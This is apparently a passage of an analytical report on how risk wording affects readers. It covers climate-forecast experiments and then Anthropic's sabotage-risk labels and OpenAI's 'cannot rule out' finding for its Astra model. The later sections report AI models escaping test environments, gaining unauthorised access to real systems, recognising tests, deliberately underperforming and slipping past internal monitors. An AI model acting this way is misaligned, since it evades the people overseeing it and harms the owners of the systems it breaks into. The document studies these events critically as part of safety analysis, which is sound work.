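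The next experiment is weaker evidence about wording. It tested, with 497 people, the effect of avoiding "unlikely" by describing the complementary outcome as "likely". Some read that warming was "unlikely" to be more than 2 °C, and others that it was "likely" to be less than 2 °C. The sea-level statements said that a rise of less than half a metre was "unlikely" or that a rise of more than that was "likely". Participants thought that the "likely" statements had better evidence behind them and that more scientists would agree with them.

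The two versions are equivalent in the IPCC's lexicon, but one uses a low-probability phrase for an outcome at the edge of the distribution, while the other uses a high-probability phrase for an outcome that covers most of it. The experiment is useful for an author deciding which outcome to report, but it cannot show what happens when only the probability phrase changes.

### Four sentences about 3 °C

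The fifth experiment in the main paper comes closest to the choice an official author faces. In it, 802 people, matched to the UK population by age, gender and political preference, read one of four IPCC statements about global warming reaching 3 °C. They estimated how many scientists would agree, said whether the statement drew attention to warming reaching 3 °C or not reaching it, and rated their concern about climate change from 1 to 4.

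| Statement | Scientists who would agree, out of 100 | Said it drew attention to 3 °C being reached | Average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3 °C | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

Participants perceived 17 points more consensus when a forecast said "a small probability" than when it said "unlikely". This effect appeared even though the forecast was attributed to the IPCC, whose purpose is to report what scientists agree on. It did not depend on whether participants had heard of the IPCC, and 76 percent had not.

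The percentage had nearly the same effects as the positive phrase. Teigen's sentence-completion experiments had suggested that a number for an undesirable outcome makes people think about it happening, and readers in this experiment reported this directly. However, "10–33%" excludes probabilities below 10 percent, which "unlikely" officially includes. Participants did not translate the statements into probabilities, so some may have taken the percentage to mean a somewhat greater risk than "unlikely."

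"It is likely that it will not" did no better than "unlikely". Juanchich and colleagues had predicted in the landslide paper that this rephrasing would still direct attention to the event not happening. They added that readers find negations such as "will not" hard to process, and that the method does not work for events in the 33–66 percent range. The result also exposes a gap in the IPCC's guidance. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend giving both sides of a risk, but an author who follows the lexicon would write that warming is unlikely to reach 3 °C and likely not to reach it, and both phrases direct attention to warming staying below 3 °C.

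### What readers already believed

The consensus question is ambiguous because it asks how many scientists would agree with a sentence, not how many agree that there is a danger. Someone who expects 3 °C of warming may assume that most scientists do too, and that they would therefore reject the sentence "It is unlikely that global warming will reach 3 °C". The same person could think most scientists would accept "There is a small probability", since that wording at least presents 3 °C as possible. A low score for "unlikely" might then mean that the reader finds the forecast too optimistic.

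The last experiment supports this reading. Before showing any forecasts, Juanchich and colleagues asked 873 people how much they expected UK temperatures and winter rainfall to change. Participants then read that a rise of a given size was "unlikely" or had "a small probability". That size depended on whether the forecast assumed low greenhouse gas emissions or a continuation of current trends.

| Forecast for 2100 | Low emissions | Current trends |
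|---|---|---|
| Temperature rise will exceed | 2.3 °C | 4.1 °C |
| Winter rainfall will increase by | 18% | 32% |

The most common expectation for temperature was a rise of 2.7 °C, so the low-emission forecast described something many people expected as "unlikely". With that wording, people thought that fewer scientists would agree and that the evidence was weaker than when the forecast used "a small probability". At 4.1 °C, which was beyond what most people expected, the wording made no significant difference to either judgment. For rainfall, where the most common expectation was an increase of 13 percent, wording had little effect on perceived consensus or evidence at either level. When Juanchich and colleagues averaged over all the forecasts, the phrase had no reliable effect on perceived consensus (p = 0.28).

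"Unlikely" lowers perceived agreement among experts mainly when it contradicts what the reader already believes, so the effect is more conditional than the title *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* suggests. If the same holds for AI, "unlikely" would make people who already expect a catastrophe doubt that experts agree, but not people who consider a catastrophe far-fetched. This is an extrapolation from weather and temperature, on which most British people already had an opinion.

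### Whether "unlikely" makes people less concerned

The researchers expected "unlikely" to reduce concern, but it did not in the experiment with four sentences. Average concern ranged from 2.64 to 2.80, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.34). With about 200 people reading each sentence, the experiment had a 90 percent chance of detecting even a small effect, so a large effect is improbable.

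One participant remarked that the negative wording could be alarming because the speaker seemed to be denying how serious the problem was. Juanchich and colleagues think positive and negative phrases may both cause alarm, for different reasons. That would fit the ambiguity in the consensus question, since a reader who thinks a forecast is too optimistic has no reason to be reassured by it. A simpler explanation is that the question was about climate change in general. Most people already have an opinion on that, and one sentence about 3 °C gives them little reason to change it.

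In the final experiment, the researchers asked how much concern and action the statement *aimed* to trigger, instead of how concerned participants felt. This time, participants gave clearly lower ratings to "unlikely" than to "a small probability". The effect appeared for both temperature and rainfall, and it was about as strong in the low-emission forecasts as in the others. After the researchers allowed for the other factors they had measured, the wording accounted for roughly 7 percent of the variation in the ratings for temperature and 5 percent for rainfall.

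The paper describes this result as a difference in concern, and its discussion states that "unlikely" projections consistently reduced concerns. This goes further than the data, because the wording made no difference in the one experiment that asked people about their own concern. In the last experiment, readers thought that someone who writes "a small probability" is trying to worry them more than someone who writes "unlikely". The two results are compatible, because readers can notice that a writer is trying to worry them without becoming more worried.

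The result does fit well with the idea of implied recommendation. In Collins and Mandel's experiments, people inferred advice from a financial forecast that contained none, and here people inferred how much the speaker wanted them to worry. Whether they act on such an inference may depend on whether they trust the speaker and whether there is anything they can do, as there was in the evacuation game.

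### From British readers to policymakers

All the participants were UK residents recruited online, and on average they rated their knowledge of climate change at 3.6 out of 10. People who rated themselves as better informed showed the same effects of wording, but none of the experiments focused on climate scientists or policymakers, and Juanchich and colleagues call for tests on both groups. Officials might respond differently, because they may know that the lexicon prescribes "unlikely" and so read no hint into the word. Familiarity with the IPCC made no difference in the experiments, but someone can have heard of the panel without having seen its table of phrases.

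None of the eight experiments measured support for a policy, willingness to pay for protection or any kind of behaviour. Juanchich and colleagues studied perceived consensus partly because doubts about whether scientists agree can increase scepticism about climate change. But they did not test whether a reader who guesses 59 scientists instead of 42 is more willing to accept a costly measure. The evacuation game is still the better evidence on precaution.

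There appears to have been no published reply to the paper in 2026 and no independent replication. The effects on attention and extreme outcomes appeared repeatedly within the paper, so they are fairly reliable. The effect on perceived consensus varied much more with the subject of the forecast, and the null result for felt concern comes from a single experiment.

The IPCC still uses its 2010 framework. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, noted that the panel had not updated it despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were unclear. The panel is now preparing its next assessment, and the IPCC (2026) scheduled an expert review of the first draft on climate physics for 10 August to 2 October. It does not seem to have announced a new set of phrases, so "unlikely" will probably remain in the next report.

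## Anthropic's "very low but not negligible"

The IPCC has a table that assigns percentages to words such as "unlikely". Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, has no such table for its *risk labels*, the graded words such as "very low" or "low" that it uses to describe a whole risk from its own models. It has reworded one of these labels several times since October 2025, once because its models had become more capable and once because it had become less sure of its own arguments.

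### From "very low" to "low"

In an October 2025 pilot report, Anthropic (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible, risk" of its model Claude Opus 4 acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic calls this sabotage risk. For example, a model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, or hide a flaw in code for a later model to exploit.

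Anthropic had not yet settled on the second half of the label. The report's introduction uses "not negligible". In the announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote both "not fully negligible" and "not completely negligible". The wordings differ slightly in meaning, since "not fully negligible" suggests a risk that one could almost ignore.

The company extended the approach to four threats in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in February. The table sets those labels beside the ones in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September. (A system card is the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of a new model.)

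| Threat | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | very low but not negligible | low |
| AI that automates research and speeds up a field dangerously | very low | low |
| AI that helps people with few resources obtain known types of chemical or biological weapon | very low but not negligible | low, but still not negligible |
| AI that helps better-equipped groups create new types | low risk, but with substantial uncertainty | below Anthropic's capability threshold |

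Anthropic changed its sabotage label in steps. In April, it rated the sabotage risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that only selected customers could use, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described the model as the best-aligned the company had released so far. But people were giving it more independent work than any earlier model, and Anthropic had found errors in its own training, monitoring and security processes. The company warned that it would have to speed up its safety measures to "keep risks low".

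The label then stayed at "very low" until August, apart from a slip. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of it with extra safeguards. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models gave the alignment risk as "low", although a later section gave it as "very low". A correction dated 25 June removed the inconsistency. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, again gave the risk as "very low", "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". In late July, Anthropic still described Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk.

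On 14 August, Anthropic raised the label to "low". It kept it there for Mythos 5.1 in September.

### Words without percentages

Anthropic said in the pilot report that it gave no number because it did not think it understood the possible routes to sabotage well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. That is a reason not to publish a single figure, but a wide range, such as 0.01 to 1 percent, would not have required such agreement. The summaries of the February and April reports also give the labels without percentages.

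The one percentage near the labels in the February report describes the size of the harm. Anthropic prioritizes sabotage that could greatly increase the probability of a global catastrophe, for example by a relative 50 percent or more. If the probability of such a catastrophe were 4 percent, a 50 percent increase would raise it to 6 percent. If the sabotage had a 1 percent chance of happening, it would add 1 percent of those 2 percentage points, or 0.02 points, to the risk of catastrophe. "Very low" therefore describes how much Anthropic's current models add to the risk, not the company's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

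In the August report, Anthropic broke the risk from misalignment into parts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through them. The company defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected after safeguards. For each kind of misalignment, it multiplies three quantities:

harm to expect = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

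On this definition, "low" describes both the size of the loss and its probability, whereas "unlikely" describes only the probability. But Anthropic fills in the formula with words instead of numbers. It calls unnoticed severe misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour "very unlikely", and it calls safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. Under the IPCC's table, "very unlikely" could mean any probability up to 10 percent. If safeguards fail 40 percent of the time, a 10 percent probability of such misalignment gives a 4 percent chance of catastrophe, while a 0.1 percent probability gives 0.04 percent. Anthropic's wording fits both results, although the first is a hundred times the second.

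### METR's agreement

The closest link between a label and a percentage comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It reviewed two of Anthropic's assessments in 2026.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed a separate report, in which Anthropic also rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". METR agreed with the rating in the same words but found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried most that the model might recognise tests and behave better in them, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. It also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

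METR (2026) was harsher in its May review, concluding that the evidence in the section on automated research did not adequately support Anthropic's "very low" rating. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 staff members whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who chose it might have had 2 percent or 45 percent in mind. METR suggested adding "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", which it considered closer to "very low". This gives some idea of how a reviewer understands "very low", but the percentage refers to replacing a researcher, and a catastrophe would require much more to go wrong.

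Five of the 16 first chose a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four put the probability below 50 percent, and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but pointed out that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk.

METR also disputed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. AI could speed up research dramatically without full automation, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic's wording is inconsistent here too, calling the risk "low for the time being" in the argument and "very low" in the summary table.

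METR said it would probably have rejected "very low" on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the label because of its own tests of the model, and because after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating an important field. Anyone who hears only that an independent reviewer endorsed "very low" won't know that the endorsement depended on evidence beyond Anthropic's.

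Anthropic and METR can agree on a label without agreeing on a probability. If Anthropic means 0.01 percent by "very low" and METR means 1 percent, they expect very different amounts of harm. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the May review, but it did not and asked for no redactions.

### Which way each half points

"Very low" resembles "the likelihood is low", which most readers in the flood experiments took as pointing away from the event. The sentence-completion test also suggests that "very low" points away from the event, and that "not negligible" turns attention back to it. People would probably complete "The risk of sabotage is very low, because …" with a reason to doubt that sabotage will happen, such as that the model is bad at hiding its plans. They would probably complete "The risk of sabotage is not negligible, because …" with a reason it could happen, such as that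 monitoring covers only part of what the model does.

This is an inference, because Juanchich and colleagues did not test "very low risk" or "not negligible" in their experiments on floods and climate. Their results for phrases with "low" came from a different kind of forecast.

"Not negligible" is a positive phrase despite its "not". Something negligible is small enough to ignore, so calling a risk "not negligible" implies that somebody should pay attention to it, which makes the phrase closer to advice than to a probability. The whole label might then imply two recommendations, not to be alarmed and to keep watching. Their order may matter, because English speakers usually put the point they want to stress after "but". "Not negligible but very low" contains the same information and sounds more reassuring.

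The April label, "higher than for previous models," instead describes a change in the risk, so readers don't have to guess from the phrasing whether the estimate has gone up, as listeners did in the experiments on information leakage. They still cannot tell by how much. The label would fit a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 percent or a much larger one.

Anthropic also reworded its explanation of the threat in April. In February, it wrote that the harm it feared would be "highly plausible" if AI models did important technical work with very little human oversight. In April, it wrote instead that the harm "would be higher", replacing a clearly positive phrase with one that doesn't indicate how probable the harm would be.

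By August "but not negligible" had gone from the sabotage label too. Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk, but "low" on its own doesn't draw attention to the possibility of sabotage. Someone who has never seen the earlier reports might find "low" more reassuring than "very low but not negligible", even though Anthropic uses it for a greater risk. An experiment could easily test this by showing each label to different people.

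### Why the label rose in August

Anthropic raised the label after several security incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a setup mistake in an outside company's test environment had given them internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests.

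According to the September system card, Anthropic believed that its arguments probably still supported a label below "low", but it raised the label to reflect greater uncertainty after these incidents. Anthropic had a Claude model with access to internal messages review a draft of the August report. The review called the decision "genuinely contested inside the company", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

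It can be correct to raise a risk rating while standing by the arguments for a lower one, if confidence in those arguments has fallen. Suppose that the probability of serious sabotage is 0.1 percent if Anthropic's arguments are sound and 5 percent if they are flawed. Someone who is 99 percent sure of the arguments should put the overall probability at about 0.15 percent (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 5). Someone who is only 90 percent sure should put it at about 0.59 percent, roughly four times as high, even though the arguments still support 0.1 percent.

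A one-word label cannot distinguish this from a case where the arguments themselves have got worse. The difference matters for precaution because doubts about the evidence call first for better tests and monitoring, while a model that has become more dangerous calls for tighter limits on its use. The IPCC keeps probability and confidence on separate scales for a similar reason. Anthropic had done something like it in February, when it labelled the risk from new types of weapon "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

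Mowshowitz agrees that uncertainty alone justifies "low", but he disputes that the arguments ever supported anything lower. The total risk includes the risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model, which Anthropic rates only "low", so by the company's own ratings the total could not be "very low". He also doubts that Anthropic is even "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from misalignment it has not noticed, since people rarely guard against problems they do not know about.

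The incidents were evidence about how well Anthropic notices misbehaviour, so The Next Web oversimplifies when it writes that the company raised the label "to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence". The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. METR's agreement in March rested partly on the absence of major incidents, and the delay shows that a few weeks without a detected incident are weaker evidence than they seem.

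In the same report, Anthropic changed its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". For sabotage, "low" expressed a loss of confidence, but this change followed the discovery of a missing safeguard. The filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its platforms for human feedback between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic used a model to search the exchanges, and staff read the most worrying ones that were not part of deliberate safety tests. Anthropic changed the rating even though they found no clearly concerning misuse.

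The risk label can rise while a model's behaviour improves. In the automated tests in Anthropic's September system card, Mythos 5.1 misbehaved less overall than Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic had rated the alignment risk "very low" for Mythos 5 in June, and rated it "low" for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 was also one of the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which the company took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anyone who compared only the two labels would think the newer model behaves worse.

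### Headlines and letters from Congress

Journalists mostly ignored the level of risk and wrote about what was new. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* came closest to a headline about the label, but it mentioned only the change ("rising"). The article explains that the risks are still low. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) also led with Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally. The Next Web considered the label less serious than the missing filters and repeatedly called the label a "number", although it was expressed in words.

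Coverage of the earlier reports was similar. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes "very low but not negligible" in its text but not in its headline. Transformer's April headline, *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, was about the model's behaviour. None of these five headlines contains the word "low". Five is a small sample, but it suggests that careful wording in a summary may not reach people who read only the news and see the worst finding or the direction of change.

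On 10 August, four days before Anthropic announced the new label, Representative Greg Casar and colleagues asked the company about the three cases in which its models had broken into other companies' systems. Casar (2026) called the incidents deeply troubling and said that important questions remained unanswered. He wrote again on 2 September, almost three weeks after the August report was published. He complained that Anthropic had not released its logs, and asked whether it could now confirm that there had been only three incidents and whether it would pause comparable training until METR had finished an independent review. The second letter does not use the terms "low" or "very low".

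These letters therefore provide no evidence about the effect of wording. The August headlines are weak evidence too, because the new label arrived together with the incidents, the missing filters and an unreleased model, any of which could have alarmed readers. The June slip was closer to an experiment, since for sixteen days the word differed while the risk assessment stayed the same. Any reactions to "low" in those weeks would be informative, but the correction was listed in a changelog alongside a hyperlink repair, so few people may have noticed the error.

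### From "low" to a cost-benefit test

Anthropic also uses the labels to argue for continuing AI development. At the end of its February summary, it says it currently believes the risk from each of the four threats is "low". "With this in mind", it believes that its AI development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do several potentially beneficial things. Elsewhere in the report, it lists benefits such as making safety practices practical and informing the world about AI.

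The argument has the right form, since a risk can be worth taking without being negligible. But a cost-benefit test needs the size of the expected loss, which can't be calculated from the word "low." If the catastrophe would kill everyone, removing a 1 percent risk would be worth $100,000 per person, as calculated earlier, while removing a 0.001 percent risk would be worth $100. Some people would call both probabilities low, but the benefits would have to be a thousand times larger to justify the first risk.

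The four labels also leave out one of the dangers of continuing. In the February report, Anthropic discusses the danger that its work might help other developers build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Anthropic was uncertain how severe this danger was, but took it seriously enough to give Fable 5 safeguards against helping people build competing models. So "risks are low for each" of the four threats could be true while the total risk of continuing was considerably higher.

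Before reaching its conclusion, Anthropic also replaced the labels for the four threats, which were "very low", "very low but not negligible" and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", with "low". This removed two qualifiers that might have made readers hesitate before they reached the sentence about continuing. When Anthropic later changed its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", the premise did not need to change because it already used "low".

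## OpenAI's "cannot rule out"

Anthropic used the word "low" to argue that it could carry on, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used "cannot rule out" to explain why it was stopping some of its work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its own rulebook.

That rulebook, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Both levels concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

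### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

In July, OpenAI models under test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then tested Astra, and the results and expert assessments led to the 7 August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its wording changed over the next four weeks.

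| Date | Astra and the Critical level, in OpenAI's words | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "cannot rule out" | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | "may have" | Kept a significant number of projects paused until they met the rules |
| 1 September | "meets" | Announced a release with limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities |
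| 3 September | "our first model to reach" | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The middle two rows come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Not every pause that summer followed from the phrase "cannot rule out." OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks, which it attributed in September to the Hugging Face break-in. Because of the August finding, it applied the strictest security rules to work on Astra and required monitoring whenever the model used tools. It also held back its largest planned training run, then restarted it on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra met the Critical level.

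### Which way the phrase points

"Cannot rule out" contains two negatives that cancel out. A reader asked to complete "We cannot rule out that Astra has reached the Critical level, because …" would probably give a reason to think it has, such as its strong test results. That would make it a positive phrase, like "possible". Some readers might write "because the tests aren't finished", which isn't a reason to think Astra has or hasn't reached that level. None of the directionality experiments described so far tested the phrase, so its direction is an inference.

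"Cannot rule out" gives no probability. The phrase would be true whether OpenAI thought the chance that Astra had reached the level was 2 percent or 90 percent. "Unlikely" at least means that the probability is below half.

Readers may still infer from the phrase that the risk has grown, because people rarely announce that they cannot rule something out if they could never rule it out. Here that inference would have been correct, because OpenAI had placed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High rather than Critical.

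OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had a Critical-level ability, which is much more probable than a catastrophe. Severe harm would also require the safeguards to fail, and either someone to misuse the model or the model to act against its instructions. If Astra had a 50 percent chance of being at the Critical level, and a model at that level had a 1 percent chance of causing severe harm, the overall chance of severe harm would be 0.5 percent.

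### "There is no evidence that"

"Cannot rule out" and "there is no evidence that" can both be true of the same test results, but the first puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to show that the model is safe, and the second puts it on whoever wants to show that the model is dangerous.

Suppose a company gives a model 20 attempts at a dangerous task, and it fails every time. The company can truthfully say, "There is no evidence that the model can do this." But a model that succeeds one time in ten would still have about a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of failing all 20 attempts. So the company can also truthfully say, "We cannot rule out that the model succeeds one time in ten."

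More testing would narrow the gap. After 300 failures in a row, a success rate of one in ten would be practically impossible. A rate of one in a hundred would still produce 300 straight failures about 5 percent of the time, and that rate could be dangerous if an attacker can try thousands of times. The calculation also assumes that the testers drew out the model's full ability. OpenAI doubts that any test can do so, and treats each result as a minimum for what a model can do.

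OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, has an example of the opposite wording. OpenAI had found that, when instructed to, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors. It added that it had "not seen evidence of" the model hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and took this as a sign that the danger might mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Since reasoning hidden this way is hard to detect, OpenAI could just as truthfully have written that it could not rule it out, which would have given readers less reason to think the danger was limited.

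"There is no evidence that" probably directs attention to the event not happening, because a reason for doubt would naturally follow the phrase. It also doesn't distinguish between a model that has failed many good tests and one that nobody has tested.

### How a rule turns a phrase into action

In the evacuation game, players read a forecast and then decided what to do, so its wording could affect the outcome only through their decisions. With a safety framework, a company can decide in advance how it will respond to a certain test result, so an engineer has to stop work even if the result doesn't alarm them.

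How a company words its rule matters most when tests don't clearly show whether a model is above or below a dangerous level, because almost any sensible rule leads to the same decision when the results are clear. The table compares the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the equivalent document in force in May 2025.

| Company | Condition | Required action |
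|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic cannot show that the model is "unlikely" to reach the threshold | Apply stricter safeguards, as if the model had passed it |
| OpenAI | The model "appears likely" to cross a threshold | Start work on safeguards |
| OpenAI | OpenAI forecasts that the model will reach Critical | Add safeguards during development |
| OpenAI | The model has reached Critical | Halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |

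If tests leave a 40 percent probability that a model has passed a threshold, Anthropic has to act because it cannot show that this is unlikely. OpenAI does not have to start work on safeguards, because 40 percent is not "likely". The rules require different responses to the same evidence and probability, regardless of how anyone reacts to the wording.

At 20 percent the result is less clear, because Anthropic's policy gave no percentage for "unlikely". The IPCC would call a 20 percent chance "unlikely", so on the wording alone Anthropic might say that it had shown enough. But the policy also required strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.

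OpenAI's April 2025 rules do not use "cannot rule out" as a condition. The measures of 7 August are closest to those for a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. If those rules had not changed by August 2026, announcing that Astra had reached Critical would have required OpenAI to halt the model's development until it had specified adequate safeguards. "Cannot rule out" sounded alarming to the public, but it let work continue wherever that work met the new security rules.

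The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework set a stricter condition, allowing further development only of models that scored "high" or below after safeguards. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still under way on 18 August, two weeks before OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical.

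### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic had used the same phrase fifteen months earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3.

To show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, Anthropic had to do four things:

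1. Identify the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could misuse the model.
2. Run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.
3. Show that people with realistic resources could not get useful results from it, even with its safety training removed.
4. Forecast informally how far further training might improve the results before the next round of tests.

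If Anthropic failed to show this, it would treat the model as having passed the threshold. In a footnote, it anticipated a long period in which it could not show that models were close to the threshold but would still be "unable to rule out the risk".

Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tasks related to such weapons, and some outside testers reported that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it had "not yet determined" that Opus 4 passed the threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would show it had. A headline could have quoted only the first half of that sentence, which was reassuring, or only the second, which was alarming. Because the rule put the burden on showing safety, only the second half affected what Anthropic did.

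Anthropic released Opus 4 with filters that detect and block help with biological weapons in conversations, and with more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. It described these safeguards as a precaution that it might remove if later tests showed the model to be below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, which came out at the same time, went through the same process, but Anthropic concluded that it did not need the stricter safeguards and released it without them.

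The rule was not the only cause. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had decided after its previous release to protect its next top model in this way, even if it had not yet determined that the protections were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to get practice in improving them. The announcement described the policy as allowing Anthropic to "err on the side of caution", which makes the safeguards sound optional, but the policy required them if the company could not show that the model was below the threshold. Both the rule and Anthropic's voluntary decision called for the safeguards, and the case cannot show what the company would have done if they had not been ready.

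### How the press paraphrased OpenAI

Of the headlines on eight news reports about the August announcement, five include the alarming word "critical", but none include "cannot rule out", the phrase that describes how far the evidence went. Earlier headlines about Anthropic's risk labels left out the reassuring word "low".

The text of Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI had not definitively classified the model. The headline's "may hit" still directs attention to the event happening, but it suggests that Astra was below the threshold and might reach it later, whereas OpenAI's statement was about what Astra could already do. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) gets the timing right, but the article says that OpenAI had not specified which of its two criteria Astra met, as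 if it had met one.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* went furthest, opening with a report that OpenAI acted after assessing Astra's abilities as "critical" and quoting "couldn't rule out" only later. OpenAI did not reach the "critical" assessment until 25 days after the announcement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* made clear that the assessment was preliminary. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* dropped the uncertainty from its headline but not from its article.

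Reports also differed from OpenAI's announcement about what the company had stopped. MacRumors' *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* both described a delayed release. The announcement gave no release date and mentioned only a pause in some internal work. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI did plan a delay, but the headlines did not show that much of the work on Astra might continue.

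The headline *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from a news report reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, was closer to what OpenAI had announced. The report discussed the pause alongside the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require AI companies to be able to shut down or suspend their models. Members of Congress had introduced the bill in July, after the Hugging Face break-in, so the wording of the August announcement cannot have prompted it.

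Most of these paraphrases still conveyed that Astra might have the capabilities, but they left out that the phrase described the limits of OpenAI's tests, and some left out the framework that linked it to a pause. OpenAI used similar paraphrases itself. By 18 August it was writing that Astra "may have" the capabilities, and on 1 September it described its earlier assessment as being that Astra "might reach" the level. Axios came closest to how OpenAI had used the phrase when it called "cannot rule out" a "designation". OpenAI had treated the phrase almost as a level between High and Critical, although the framework has no such level.

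### If nothing can ever be ruled out

Critics can object that almost nothing can be ruled out, so a company could use the phrase to justify any measure it liked. OpenAI's own view of testing supports this objection, because if each test shows only the minimum that a model can do, no number of failed attempts proves that it lacks an ability. Anthropic (2026) ran into this problem in February 2026, when it wrote in its policy change log that "confidently ruling out" one threshold, for automated AI research, was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. It still concluded that its latest model was below the threshold.

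The phrase could also serve as publicity, because a model that may be dangerously good at hacking may also be very good at defending against hackers. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The August announcement ends with the benefits of such models for defenders.

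But the precautions were burdensome for mere publicity. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, and Astra came out weeks late. Not all investors think warnings are good for business, either. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive to tone down his warnings. This does not prove that OpenAI's motives were pure, since a company can take a real precaution and also enjoy the attention.

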